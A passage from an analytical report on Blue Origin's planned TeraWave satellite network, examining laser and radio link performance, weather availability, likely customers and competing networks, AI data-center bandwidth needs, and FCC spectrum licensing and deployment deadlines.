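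The first problem for a laser link to the ground is turbulence in the atmosphere. Pockets of warmer and cooler air bend light by slightly different amounts, which is also why stars twinkle. Parts of the beam arrive out of step, and the focused spot blurs and jumps off the tiny fiber, so the signal can fade many times a second.

Ground stations correct much of this with adaptive optics. A sensor measures how the air has distorted the incoming light, and a flexible mirror changes shape hundreds or thousands of times a second to cancel the distortion. TBIRD's ground station in California used such a system with a telescope 1 m across. Even so, Riesing and colleagues assume in their model of the link that an average of about three-quarters of the light is lost at the entrance to the fiber. They expect that a telescope 25 cm across could use a simple tilting mirror instead, which would make terminals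 cheaper. But it would collect only a sixteenth as much light.

Turbulence disrupts an uplink more than a downlink, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Lift Off for Space Lasers*. The uplink passes through the air first, so a small bend near the ground becomes a large miss thousands of kilometers later. Satellites also have less room for adaptive optics. A ground station can distort its outgoing beam in the opposite way so that the air straightens it, but because the station aims ahead of the satellite, the uplink passes through slightly different air from the downlink that the sensor measures. Since Blue Origin promises the same speed in both directions, it cannot avoid this problem by making the uplink slower.

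### Clouds and spare sites

Adaptive optics does not help with clouds. Thin high cloud weakens a beam, while thick cloud blocks it completely, sometimes for days. Operators usually handle this the same way they handle rain at the radio gateways, with spare ground stations in places with different weather. These stations don't have to be in deserts. One interviewee told SpaceNews that plenty of dry places have good enough weather if an operator does not depend on any single site.

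Suppose each site has a clear sky 60% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all n sites are cloudy at once is then 0.4ⁿ, or about 1% for five sites. The last column of the table shows the chance if a large weather system covers all the sites at once for 5% of the year, while each site is still clear 60% of the time overall.

| Sites | At least one clear, independent weather | Hours a year with none clear | At least one clear, with shared cloud 5% of the time |
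|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 3,504 | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 1,402 | 82.1% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 561 | 90.2% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 90 | 94.4% |
| 8 | 99.93% | 6 | 95.0% |

When sites share the same cloud, adding more of them cannot raise availability above 95%. Neighboring sites usually do share cloud, because they lie under the same fronts and have the same cloudy seasons. Adding one site in a different climate improves availability more than adding several in the same region.

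A connection between two customers needs a clear sky at both ends. If each customer has one terminal and a clear sky 60% of the time, the connection works 36% of the time. With five independent sites at each end, it works about 98% of the time, which still leaves more than a week of interruptions in total each year.

Blue Origin could build spare sites for its own ground stations, but they would not help a data center that wants a telescope on its roof. The data center would have to reach them by fiber, often over hundreds of kilometers, and that fiber would also have to carry 6 Tbps. A company with access to such fiber might not need a satellite to reach a city on the same continent. The case for a satellite is stronger across an ocean, where there are fewer fiber routes and a broken cable can take weeks to repair.

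A customer that switched to the radio links because of clouds would get at most about 1/42 of the laser speed. A petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would take about 22 minutes at 6 Tbps and more than 15 hours at 144 Gbps. The radio links could be enough for the most important traffic, but they would be too slow for a customer that needed several terabits per second.

Some customers, such as those sending backups or large scientific datasets, might be able to wait a few hours for the sky to clear. A laser that runs at 6 Tbps 60% of the time still averages 3.6 Tbps, far more than the radio service. These transfers suit the technology much better than the "mission-critical" connections Blue Origin emphasizes.

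### What engineers have demonstrated

The fastest tests took place between fixed points on the ground. In 2017 the German Aerospace Center (DLR) sent 13.16 Tbps on 54 wavelengths over 10.45 km. A team led by ETH Zurich sent about 1 Tbps on a single wavelength over 53 km, from a mountaintop in the Alps to an observatory near Bern. Wiley Industry News (2023) reported that standard techniques could easily raise this to 40 Tbps by using 40 wavelengths, but the researchers left that step to their industry partners. In 2025 a test in Eindhoven, the Netherlands, reached 5.7 Tbps over 4.6 km.

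These tests are good evidence that light can carry 6 Tbps through turbulent air. A horizontal path near the ground can be more turbulent than the path to a satellite, since most turbulence is in the lowest part of the atmosphere. But the equipment filled laboratory racks, the telescopes did not have to follow a moving target, and the teams often recorded the signal and decoded it afterward on a computer.

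NICT's *World's First Successful 2 Tbit/s Free-Space Optical Communication Using Small Optical Terminals* (2025) describes a test with more practical equipment. In April 2025, NICT, a Japanese government research institute, sent 2 Tbps over 7.4 km across Tokyo. The link used five wavelengths of 400 Gbps, each of which could drop to 100 Gbps in poor conditions. The terminals weighed about 13 and 28 kg, and the electronics that encode the data fit on a board 20 cm square. Three such systems side by side would give 6 Tbps, but the test covered only about a thousandth of the distance from the ground to TeraWave's lowest MEO satellites.

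Laser links from satellites to the ground have been much slower. On 17 May 2023, TBIRD sent 4.8 terabytes to the ground during a five-minute pass, averaging about 128 Gbps and only briefly reaching 200 Gbps. In January 2026, the Aerospace Information Research Institute's *China Hits 120 Gbps in Satellite-to-ground Laser Communications* (2026) reported a peak of 120 Gbps from the satellite AIRSAT-02 to a station on the high, dry Pamir Plateau. The team doubled the satellite's earlier speed by changing only its software.

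Two tests in 2026 covered longer distances than TeraWave needs. ESA (2026), the European Space Agency, and its partners connected an aircraft to a geostationary satellite. In Yunnan, Chinese researchers kept up a two-way link with a geosynchronous satellite for more than three hours and needed only four seconds to establish it, according to CASC, China's main state-owned space contractor. The tests compare with TeraWave's plan as follows:

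| Link | Distance | Highest rate | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBIRD to ground | At least 530 km | 200 Gbps down | 5 minutes |
| AIRSAT-02 to ground | Hundreds of km | 120 Gbps down | 108 seconds |
| Aircraft and geostationary satellite | 36,000 km | 2.6 Gbps | Several minutes |
| Yunnan and geosynchronous satellite | 40,740 km | 1 Gbps each way | More than 3 hours |
| TeraWave's plan | 8,000 to 24,200 km | 6,000 Gbps, symmetrical | Continuous, weather permitting |

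TeraWave's 6 Tbps would be 30 times TBIRD's peak rate, sent from at least 15 times as far away. At that speed, sending all the data from TBIRD's best pass would take 6.4 seconds. TBIRD and AIRSAT-02 sent data at high speed only downward, while TeraWave would need the same speed in both directions. None of the four tests combined high speed, long distance and long duration.

### How much of the gap is a matter of power?

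The light that reaches a telescope falls with the square of the distance, and a faster link needs proportionally more light. By this measure, sending 6 Tbps from 8,000 km is about 6,800 times as demanding as TBIRD's link, but TBIRD was a shoebox-sized satellite with a deliberately wide beam and less than 1 W of laser power. It is only about 110 times as demanding as the aircraft test.

Riesing and colleagues also predicted that a better version of TBIRD, with four wavelengths, a narrower beam and a 60 cm ground telescope, could send up to 800 Gbps from LEO with the same laser power of 0.9 W. Scaled up to 6 Tbps from a satellite directly overhead at 8,000 km, this design would need about 400 W. With a beam four times narrower still and a 1 m telescope, it would need about 9 W from 8,000 km and about 84 W from 24,200 km. This rough estimate assumes the satellite can aim the narrower beam well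 enough, but it suggests that laser power would not be the main obstacle for the lower shells.

The electronics could need more power than the laser. Each of TBIRD's 100 Gbps modems drew about 20 W. A satellite connecting two customers at 6 Tbps would need 60 of them for each customer, or 120 in total, which would draw about 2.4 kW. Newer modems are more efficient, and K2's first satellite, launched in March 2026, has a 20 kW power system, so this is feasible on a large satellite. Removing the heat continuously may be harder. TBIRD could have run for only about 18 minutes before some parts became too hot. A bent-pipe satellite could do without the modems by amplifying the light and sending it on without decoding it, but it would also pass on the noise from the uplink.

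Customers also need suitable terminals. SES is testing optical ground stations that handle 10 Gbps in each direction, according to Mobile Europe's *SES partners swap radio for lasers in space*. A transportable British military terminal, tested in May 2026, also reaches 10 Gbps. Its developer told Janes that the next version would exceed 100 Gbps and later ones should exceed 1 Tbps. At its full speed of 6 Tbps, one TeraWave connection would carry as much data as 600 terminals running at 10 Gbps.

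### The skeptics and Blue Origin's answers

Thépaut sees the availability of laser links to the ground as one of TeraWave's two biggest technical risks, along with rain on the radio links. He calls both "largely unproven at scale, particularly for user terminals". He also sees a tension between the lower availability of lasers and the critical uses Blue Origin has in mind. This objection is harder to answer than doubts about speed, because better electronics will not stop clouds from blocking the lasers.

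NICT's schedule gives some support to the doubts about timing. In December 2025, NICT aimed to achieve links of several terabits per second between satellites and the ground within ten years, whereas Blue Origin plans to begin deployment in late 2027. But NICT is a research institute working with very small satellites, which lack the space and power for its 2 Tbps modem, and Blue Origin could build much larger ones. Blue Origin could also launch the first LEO satellites in 2027 and add the MEO layer later, since its announcement gave no separate date for the lasers.

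The reserved speeds that Plucinsky promised address congestion, but they would help little under thick cloud. Caton and Bergin noted that Blue Origin had not published a full plan for dealing with the weather. The company's strongest answer is in its release, which presents TeraWave as a complement to fiber. If a customer normally uses cables, clouds would matter only while the cables were down.

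## Who would use it, and what they can buy instead

Blue Origin names four main uses for TeraWave: linking data centers, backing up fiber, quickly connecting places that lack fiber, and carrying government traffic. According to SpaceNews, the FCC application ties the need for such links to the growth of cloud services, artificial intelligence (AI) and real-time transfers between data centers. Techstrong IT also mentions disaster recovery and replication, in which a company keeps an up-to-date copy of its data at a second site.

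Telco Magazine's *Blue Origin's Strategy for 6Tbps TeraWave Satellite Network* quotes chief executive Dave Limp as promising "backup connectivity during outages". Blue Origin's release refers to remote, rural and suburban areas where "diverse fiber paths" would be expensive, slow or impossible to build. That wording covers both places without fiber and places that have one cable and need a second.

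In its application, Blue Origin describes government users as customers for whom "downtime risk is not tolerable". It promises service even where cables are "unavailable, degraded, or deliberately denied", which would include sabotage (quoted in Saha, *Blue Origin steps into the spotlight with a 6 Tbps space network*).

### Moving a petabyte

Suppose a company wants to copy a petabyte of data, about 200,000 films in high definition, to another data center. A petabyte is 8 million billion bits, so at 1 Gbps the transfer takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The same calculation gives these times for other connections, if each runs at full speed without interruption:

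| Connection | Sending speed | Time for one petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink, upper end of typical uploads | 30 Mbps | 8.5 years |
| Amazon Leo's fastest antenna | 400 Mbps | 231 days |
| Ordinary business fiber | 1 Gbps | 93 days |
| TeraWave by radio | 144 Gbps | 15.4 hours |
| One wavelength on a long-distance fiber | 400 Gbps | 5.6 hours |
| TeraWave by laser | 6 Tbps | 22 minutes |

The company could also ship the data on hard disks. A petabyte fits on 34 disks of 30 terabytes each, which a courier could deliver the next day. Filling each disk takes more than a day, as does reading it at the other end, so the transfer would take three or four days. TeraWave's radio service would be faster, but a company that moves a petabyte once a year might not pay much for the extra speed.

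Few customers could make full use of the laser. To send data at 6 Tbps, a data center would have to read 750 gigabytes from storage every second. That would take about 3,000 hard disks or more than 100 fast solid-state drives working at once. Large cloud companies have such equipment, but they also have the most fiber.

### Why two cables can fail together

Companies that cannot tolerate an outage usually buy two connections. This helps only if the connections have route diversity, meaning they follow physically separate paths. If two cables share a trench, one excavator can cut both. A company may not know it has this problem, since two telecom providers can lease fibers in the same cable or run their cables over the same bridge.

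Suppose each of two connections is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If the failures are independent, both are down together for about 32 seconds a year. If one failure in ten affects both, they are down together for about 53 minutes, 100 times as long.

Subsea cables can fail together too. In March 2024 a suspected underwater landslide off Ivory Coast damaged four of them and disrupted the internet in much of West Africa. Tonga had only one international cable when a volcanic eruption broke it in January 2022, and the repair took about five weeks.

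A satellite link shares no trench or seabed with the cables, so it can be a useful backup even if it is not very reliable. In the example above, a backup that works 98% of the time would cut the 53 minutes to about one, as long as the same bad weather did not disrupt both the cables and the satellite link. The backup also has to leave the building by its own route, and its gateway must not depend on the broken cable.

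It is less clear how Blue Origin would sell this service cheaply. A backup for a connection that fails nine hours a year sits idle 99.9% of the time. An operator could sell the same spare capacity to many customers, because their cables rarely fail at the same time. But Blue Origin has promised each customer reserved speeds, so customers would have to pay for capacity they seldom need, or use the link for everyday traffic as well.

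### Fiber is hard to beat where it exists

One wavelength on a long-distance fiber typically carries 100 or 400 Gbps, and a large customer can lease many wavelengths or whole fibers. A pair of fibers on land can carry more than 20 Tbps, over three times the capacity of a TeraWave MEO satellite, and one cable can contain hundreds of pairs.

Subsea cables have fewer fibers, but Amitié, which connects the United States with Britain and France, can carry up to 400 Tbps. Matching that would take 67 of TeraWave's 128 MEO satellites, all at full speed. Such cables cost very roughly $300 million, so to compete on construction cost alone, each satellite would have to cost about $4.5 million, including launch. A large satellite with terabit lasers seems likely to cost far more.

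Prices for customers differ even more. A 100 Gbps wavelength between New York and London costs very roughly $10,000 a month, or $100 per Gbps. The nearest satellite comparison is Starlink's community gateway, a high-capacity link for internet providers in remote places. SpaceX introduced it in 2023 at a listed price of $75,000 a month per Gbps, plus $1.25 million upfront. At that rate, 144 Gbps would cost $10.8 million a month. Blue Origin could charge much less than that and still be far more expensive than fiber on a busy route.

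In Fierce Network's *Bezos’ Blue Origin plans new satellite network with enterprise focus*, Joe Madden of the research firm Mobile Experts considers space ideal for long-distance links because light travels faster there than in glass. TeraWave's LEO satellites would have this advantage, but the 6 Tbps service would lose it because its signals would travel farther, through MEO satellites.

Satellites compare better with fiber on construction time. A new land route can take a year or more because the builder needs permission from every landowner and local authority along the way, and a subsea cable usually takes several years. A customer could use TeraWave while waiting for fiber, but one that plans to switch later is worth less to Blue Origin than one that plans to stay.

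### Other satellite networks

Starlink's business customers get downloads of up to 500 Mbps and typical uploads of 10 to 30 Mbps, according to TechFinitive's *What’s happened to Amazon Leo, the long heralded rival to Starlink?* In January, SiliconANGLE (2026) gave the maximum download speed as 400 Mbps. SpaceX has promised 1 Gbps.

Amazon has developed three antennas for Amazon Leo, with maximum download speeds of 100 Mbps, 400 Mbps and 1 Gbps. *Amazon builds 1,000th satellite, says space internet service is weeks away* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that 396 of Amazon's satellites were in orbit. Select business customers have been testing the service since November 2025.

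SES's O3b mPOWER is the only working network in the table below that uses MEO. Telesat Lightspeed and Logos Space Services are both planned LEO networks for companies and governments. Logos has FCC approval for more than 4,000 satellites and, like Blue Origin, wants to use the Q/V-band.

The speeds are per customer. The round-trip times are calculated minimums for a request and its reply through one satellite directly overhead. Actual times are longer, usually a few tens of milliseconds for Starlink.

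| Network | Status in late 2026 | Highest speed for one customer | Minimum round trip | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and subsea fiber | Working | 100 to 400 Gbps per wavelength, and many wavelengths if needed | 1 ms per 100 km of cable | Almost all large companies and governments |
| Starlink | Working | 0.5 Gbps down, typically 0.01 to 0.03 Gbps up | 7 ms | More than 10 million subscribers |
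| SES O3b mPOWER | Working, with more satellites planned | Several Gbps | 107 ms | Telecom operators, governments, cruise lines |
| Amazon Leo | Partly deployed | 1 Gbps down, 0.4 Gbps up | 8 ms | Households, companies, governments |
| Telesat Lightspeed | Planned | Several Gbps | About 17 ms | Companies, governments |
| Logos | Planned | No figure found | About 12 ms | Companies, governments |
| TeraWave by radio | Planned | 144 Gbps each way | 7 ms | Up to about 100,000 sites in all |
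| TeraWave by laser | Planned | 6,000 Gbps each way | 107 to 323 ms | Included in the same 100,000 |

On paper, TeraWave's radio service would be 144 times as fast as Amazon Leo for downloads and 360 times as fast for uploads, but customers can test only Leo so far.

Analysts disagree about which of these networks is the closest rival. Roger Entner of Recon Analytics told Saha that TeraWave's focus on business customers puts it closer to Lightspeed than to Starlink. Jean-Baptiste Thépaut of Novaspace thinks TeraWave does not compete directly with Lightspeed, which depends on fairly cheap terminals and predictable availability. He expects TeraWave to compete most directly with O3b mPOWER, for customers who care more about capacity than about terminal size or cost. He still thinks TeraWave could take some of the most demanding customers from Lightspeed and from OneWeb, the LEO network that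 the European operator Eutelsat already runs.

Governments also care about the operator's nationality. Blue Origin told the FCC that TeraWave would advance American national and economic security, which may help it win contracts in Washington but could count against it in Europe. Eutelsat spokesperson Joanna Darlington told SpaceNews that governments increasingly want control over critical infrastructure, and offered OneWeb as a European alternative. Eutelsat benefits from this argument, but a government worried about foreign control of its cables could reasonably worry about foreign satellites too.

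### The case for demand

TeraWave would not need many customers to match Starlink, which earned $10.6 billion in 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). It would earn as much from 100,000 sites if each paid about $8,800 a month. That is a lot for a small office but not for a data center, a military base or an internet provider that serves a whole town.

Governments have already shown they will pay for this kind of service. Telesat signed a $1.9 billion contract with the Canadian government for military communications in the Arctic, and will expand its Lightspeed constellation as a result (Jewett, *Telesat Expands Lightspeed Constellation for Arctic Military Satcom Program*, August 2026). The deal shows that a company can win a large customer before its constellation is in service, though Canada had an obvious reason to choose a Canadian company.

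Thépaut calls the case for data centers using TeraWave compelling in theory. He told SpaceNews that data centers have rarely bought satellite capacity, but that tens of Gbps by radio and perhaps terabits per second by laser could change that. He thinks this applies especially to edge data centers, which are smaller facilities close to their users. He does not expect TeraWave to replace fiber for hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers.

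Some competitors support the case for TeraWave. Manik Vinnakota of Telesat said it could provide backup when subsea cables break, or a second connection for data centers with little room for antennas. He added that Telesat is not active in those areas, so the admission is unlikely to hurt its business. Rivada, which is developing its own constellation, said Blue Origin's plan confirms the strong demand for business connections in LEO. Its opinion is weaker evidence because it has to persuade its own investors that this demand exists.

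### What AI would need

AI could create demand for fast links, but the amount of data depends on the task. The following estimates are not Blue Origin's.

Answering questions in text takes very little bandwidth, much less than video. An answer of 1,000 words is about 6 kilobytes, so a 144 Gbps link could carry 3 million of them every second.

Copying a finished model to another data center is also manageable. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers set during training) takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Copying it would take less than two minutes at 144 Gbps. At 1 Gbps it would take about four and a half hours, which is fast enough for many purposes.

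Training one model across several data centers is the best argument for terabit speeds. All the computers usually combine their results after every step, and a step often takes only seconds. For the same trillion-parameter model, two sites might have to send each other about 2 terabytes each time. This would take about 3 seconds at 6 Tbps and almost 2 minutes at 144 Gbps, so only the laser would be fast enough, and a thick cloud could halt the training. Researchers have developed methods that exchange results only once every few hundred steps. These would make the radio service practical, but would also let companies use slower, cheaper connections.

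Training data can run to many petabytes, especially for video, and it has to get to wherever there is enough electricity for a new data center. If that place is remote, TeraWave could be useful early on, but the owner would probably build fiber for the long term. Laying fiber underground in the United States costs about $60,000 per km, so a 200 km route would cost about $12 million, while a large AI data center costs billions.

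### The case against

Places that need terabits usually have fiber already. If a home uses an average of 3 Mbps at the busiest time of day, 144 Gbps is enough for a town of 48,000 homes, and 6 Tbps is enough for a region of 2 million homes. A remote mine with 1,000 workers, each watching a video at 5 Mbps, would need only 5 Gbps. An internet provider on an island might well want tens of Gbps, but it is much harder to think of a place that needs 6 Tbps and has no good cable.

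The main exceptions are places that have lost their cables or fear losing them. A region with several million people could use terabits per second during a subsea outage, but somebody would have to pay for the terminals and reserve the capacity years before the cables broke. Jack Gold of the consultancy J.Gold Associates told Fierce Network that he was skeptical of the 6 Tbps figure, and that useful speed also depends on how much data gets through intact. This matters most to a customer relying on TeraWave in an emergency.

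Madden thinks Blue Origin designed TeraWave for Amazon's data centers and would then offer it to other large data centers. Amazon could use a network of this size, but neither company has announced such an arrangement. Amazon also plans to move large amounts of data over its own second-generation Leo satellites.

Amazon's competitors in cloud computing, such as Microsoft and Google, are another possible market because they might prefer a supplier that does not compete with them. Analysys Mason's *Amazon Leo and TeraWave could fast track the next big space market* describes Amazon Leo as deeply integrated with Amazon's cloud. Converge Digest suggested that TeraWave, by contrast, could present itself as neutral between cloud providers. However, Amazon has since invested in Blue Origin, so its competitors may no longer see TeraWave as neutral.

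By early December 2026, no named customer, signed contract or published price for TeraWave had turned up. Amazon Leo's business testers, by contrast, already include Hunt Energy, an energy company that wanted a private link for its operations. Blue Origin announced TeraWave less than a year ago, and military or cloud customers may prefer to keep early agreements secret. Blue Origin could become a large user through Project Sunrise, its proposed data centers in orbit, but that would not show that anyone else wants the service. A large order before the first launch, like the one Canada placed with Telesat, would be much better evidence of demand than any forecast so far.

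## The license: radio frequencies, deadlines and crowded orbits

Blue Origin needs a license from the FCC to launch or operate TeraWave. It applied on 21 January 2026, and the FCC accepted the application for filing on 27 February. The file number is SAT-LOA-20260120-00033 and the network's call sign is S00788.

Acceptance means only that FCC staff found the application fit to consider "upon initial review", and they can still return it if it turns out to break the rules. Acceptance also opens a period for objections, normally 30 days, which for TeraWave ended around 30 March.

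By early December 2026 there was no sign of a grant, and the acceptance in February was the latest known step. The FCC approval that Blue Origin received in March was for its lunar lander, Blue Moon MK1, not TeraWave. The FCC's *Actions Taken* (2026) lists the approval under the call sign S3206, which an earlier FCC notice shows is the lander's.

A wait of ten months is not unusual. Logos Space Services waited 15 months for its constellation's license, and Amazon waited more than four years for permission to launch the second generation of Leo. If TeraWave takes as long as Logos did, the license will come in April 2027, about half a year before Blue Origin plans to begin deployment. The FCC recently worked faster for SpaceX, approving its plan for a million data center satellites on 25 November, about ten months after the company applied (Jewett, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX’s 1-Million Satellite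 Orbital Data Center Constellation*).

An FCC license would not be enough to serve customers worldwide. Each country decides for itself whether TeraWave's terminals may transmit from its territory.

### The frequencies and who else uses them

The application covers these bands:

| Frequencies | Direction | Others with a claim in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 to 42.0 GHz | Down | Mobile networks, up to 40 GHz |
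| 47.2 to 50.2 and 50.4 to 51.4 GHz | Up | Mobile networks, up to 48.2 GHz |
| 71 to 76 GHz | Down | Radio links between phone towers |
| 81 to 86 GHz | Up | Radio links between phone towers, radio telescopes |
| 18.8 to 19.3 GHz | Down | Other satellite networks, including Amazon Leo |
| 28.6 to 29.1 GHz | Up | Other satellite networks, including Amazon Leo |
| 2,200 to 2,290 MHz | Down | Mainly government spacecraft |
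| 2,025 to 2,110 MHz | Up | Government spacecraft, television news crews |

The gap between 50.2 and 50.4 GHz protects weather satellites, which measure the faint natural radiation of oxygen there to work out air temperature.

Mobile networks have priority over satellites in more than half of the downlink spectrum for American customers. A customer near a 5G transmitter that uses those frequencies could rely only on the range from 40 to 42 GHz. At 4 bits per second per hertz and with both polarizations, one satellite could then send that customer 16 Gbps instead of 36. This would rarely matter at a remote mine, but it could at a data center on the edge of a city.

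### What Blue Origin wants the FCC to waive

Blue Origin asked for exceptions from several rules, in order to get TeraWave started quickly, according to GeekWire. The FCC's notice lists only the rule numbers, so the reasons in this table are partly inferences:

| Rule | What it requires | Likely reason for the request |
|---|---|---|
| 25.155(b) and 25.157(c) | Competing applications for the same frequencies go through a processing round | The last round for these frequencies had closed in 2021 |
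| 2.106(a) | Operators use each band only for certain purposes | The S-band ranges are mainly for government spacecraft |
| 25.146(a)(1) | Signals stay below set strengths at the ground | One of the limits is unworkable for thousands of satellites |
| 25.112(a) and 25.114(c) | The application is complete, with technical data on a standard form | The form does not suit a network like this |

The notice's reference to 25.257(c) looks like a typing error for 25.157(c). In its later application for Project Sunrise, Blue Origin cited 25.155(b) and 25.157(c) together. That application also had a heading on the "limitations" of the standard form.

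The rule on signal strength is an older one that fits large constellations poorly. In part of the Ka-band, an international formula lowers the limit for satellites near the horizon as a network grows. For a network of N satellites, where N is more than 288, the limit drops by (N + 402)/69 decibels. For TeraWave's 5,280 LEO satellites, that is 82 dB, so each signal would have to be about 170 million times weaker than one from a network of 50 satellites. Other operators of large constellations have asked for the same exception.

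Blue Origin did not ask the FCC to waive its deployment deadlines or the bond that backs them for TeraWave, though it requested both waivers for Project Sunrise, according to a separate FCC notice. This suggests that in January Blue Origin either expected to launch TeraWave on time or did not want to give the FCC a reason to doubt that it would.

### Processing rounds

Satellites from different networks can use the same frequencies as long as they are in different parts of a customer's sky. When two of them line up, the customer's antenna receives both signals, and one drowns out or degrades the other.

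The FCC therefore groups applications into processing rounds. It announces a cut-off date, and everyone who applies by then gets equal rights to the band. Under the rules in force when Blue Origin filed, operators in the same round first try to agree on how to avoid interference. If they fail, they divide the band while their satellites are lined up. Two networks would each get half, so a 36 Gbps TeraWave link would drop to 18 Gbps.

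Operators in a later round have weaker rights. Before they start service, they must reach an agreement with each operating network from an earlier round or show the FCC that they will not harmfully interfere with it. Under a 2023 rule, they gain equal status ten years after the first license in their own round.

The FCC has held three application rounds for the V-band, its name for the frequencies TeraWave plans to use for customer connections. The second round drew twelve applicants, according to Payload. The table includes only the networks most relevant to TeraWave.

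| V-band round | Network | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| First, opened in 2016 | SpaceX, initial second-generation satellites | 7,500 |
| Second, opened in 2021 | Amazon Leo, both generations | 7,736 |
| Third, opened in 2026 | Logos | 4,178 |
| Third, opened in 2026 | SpaceX, additional second-generation satellites | 7,500 |
| Third or later | TeraWave | 5,408 |

Amazon already has permission to use the frequencies that Blue Origin wants for TeraWave's customers, and it has priority over Blue Origin in using them. The two companies would probably reach an agreement with each other more easily than with SpaceX.

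If SpaceX flew all 15,000 of its satellites at about 480 km and used the band on each of them, about 66 would be more than 25° above a customer's horizon. If a TeraWave satellite must appear at least 5° away from all of them, roughly a third of the 27 TeraWave satellites in view would line up too closely with a SpaceX satellite to be usable at any moment. That would leave about 18, which is enough for a customer who needs one satellite and probably for a customer who needs four. The estimate is pessimistic because a Starlink satellite interferes only when it is transmitting to someone nearby. Adding Amazon's and Logos's satellites would further reduce the number of usable TeraWave satellites.

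### The Logos precedent and the July cut-off

Logos applied in October 2024 for much the same frequencies as Blue Origin later did, including the E-band. It had missed the second V-band round by three years but asked the FCC to include it anyway. The FCC refused, but on 30 January 2026, nine days after Blue Origin applied, it granted Logos a license on the condition that Logos take part in a future round. The FCC also licensed SpaceX's additional satellites on the same condition.

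Blue Origin has argued that TeraWave can share spectrum and would not keep other operators out of the band, according to Via Satellite (2026). The Logos case suggests that the FCC will accept this argument for licensing TeraWave without waiting for a round, but not for giving it a better rank.

The future round came four months later. On 5 June, the FCC notice *Space Bureau Opens Processing Rounds* (2026) opened a third round for the V-band and a third for the Ku- and Ka-bands, both with a cut-off of 6 July. The FCC placed Logos and SpaceX in the V-band round automatically because they already had conditional licenses. Late applicants still waiting for a decision on a waiver had to ask to join by the cut-off.

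The notice does not name Blue Origin, but this description fits TeraWave. Blue Origin would have had to add a short supplement to its application, listing the bands it wanted the FCC to consider in the round. It is unclear whether the company did. No such request has been reported, but the trade press could easily miss a supplement in the FCC's database.

If Blue Origin joined by the cut-off, TeraWave will have the same rights as Logos and SpaceX's additional satellites. If it did not, the FCC can still grant the waiver and a license, but it warned that later requests "may not be entitled to shared use of this spectrum with equal status". Blue Origin would then have to work around about 11,700 more satellites if Logos and SpaceX launch them all. It could switch customers to other satellites or lower its power, but both make it harder to guarantee the reserved speeds it has promised. Missing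 the cut-off would be a manageable handicap, and it would matter most where several networks have customers.

The June rounds don't include the gateways' E-band. SpaceX received permission for that band in 2024, again on the condition that it join a future round, so Blue Origin may still get equal rights there. Gateways are also easier to protect than customer sites because the operator can choose their location.

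### Half in six years, all in nine

A license also comes with deadlines, called milestones, meant to stop companies from holding frequencies they don't use. Under the older rules, an operator had to have half of its satellites (which would be 2,704 for TeraWave) working within six years of the grant and all of them within nine.

The FCC's *Kuiper Systems LLC Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026) explains the penalties. An operator that misses the first deadline loses its bond and may keep only the satellites it has in orbit on that day. An operator that meets the first deadline gets the bond back, but if it misses the second, the FCC limits its license to the satellites already working. The bond started at $1 million and rose to $5 million over six years, so losing the right to launch the remaining satellites would hurt a company building thousands of them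 far more than losing the bond.

If the FCC licensed TeraWave in April 2027 on these terms, Blue Origin would need 2,704 satellites in orbit by April 2033 and the other 2,704 by April 2036. If it began launching in October 2027, it would have to average 41 satellites a month until the first deadline and 75 a month after that. Amazon averaged about 25 a month between January and October 2026.

### How the FCC treated Amazon Leo

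Amazon had to have 1,616 satellites working by 30 July 2026. In January, with 180 launched and about 700 expected by the deadline, it asked for two more years or a waiver. It blamed a shortage of rockets, technical problems, bad weather and government launches that took priority over its own. By June it had about 330 in orbit, according to Fierce Network's *FCC waives Amazon Leo’s July 2026 satellite launch deadline*.

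Several business groups supported Amazon. SpaceX did not object to further launches, but it wanted the FCC to move all the late satellites to a new processing round, where they would have weaker rights.

On 5 June the FCC let Amazon keep launching but kept the final deadline of 30 July 2029. Satellites that missed the July halfway deadline temporarily lose their priority over other networks. They get it back on 30 March 2028, or earlier if Amazon reaches 1,616 satellites. Amazon can shorten the penalty by five months by certifying that it has built all the satellites it needs for the halfway mark and has bought the launches. Amazon also had to give up its bond.

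Amazon had 396 satellites in orbit in October 2026. To reach all 3,232 by the final deadline, it would have to add about 85 a month, more than three times its pace this year.

The decision is encouraging for Blue Origin because it means a late operator can keep its license. But the FCC gave reasons that would be harder for Blue Origin to use. Amazon had invested more than $10 billion and promised to give American households an alternative to Starlink. TeraWave isn't for households, so Blue Origin would have to cite other public benefits, such as national security.

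The FCC also accepted that the shortage of launches was largely outside Amazon's control. Blue Origin plans to use its own rocket, New Glenn, so a delay to that rocket would look more like the company's own fault. Kratos listed New Glenn among the rockets Amazon was waiting for.

### The new rules of July 2026

On 22 July 2026 the FCC (2026) voted to replace its satellite licensing rules, known as Part 25, with a new set called Part 100. The agency promised a faster "licensing assembly line" and clearer criteria for deciding whether an application serves the public interest. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)* (2026), called the change the most comprehensive rewrite of these rules in decades.

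Processing rounds are now voluntary. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that a round will take place every year from 1 January to 31 October, in bands that the FCC announces in advance. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 3)* (2026) gives the first ones as the Ka-, Ku-, Q- and V-bands. The choice between joining a round and staying out affects the deadlines and the bond:

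| | Older rules | New rules, in a round | New rules, outside a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | Half in six years, all in nine | The same | Much looser |
| Bond | Yes, rising over time | Yes, falling over time | None |

An operator that misses a deadline can now also lose spectrum priority, much as Amazon did.

The deadlines for SpaceX's data center satellites show how loose the schedule can now be. SpaceX must have its first satellite in orbit by November 2033 and the whole constellation by November 2040, according to *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026). Under the older rules, it would have needed half a million satellites in orbit by November 2032. If Blue Origin got a license in April 2027 with the same schedule, it could wait until 2034 to launch its first satellite.

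Blue Origin faces a difficult choice about whether to be part of a processing round. If Caleb Henry of Quilty Space is right that significant launches will not start before the 2030s, the company would probably miss a 2033 deadline for deploying half the network and would be safer outside a round. But staying outside would probably weaken its claim to the frequencies, and customers who pay for reserved speeds need a network that other operators cannot easily interfere with.

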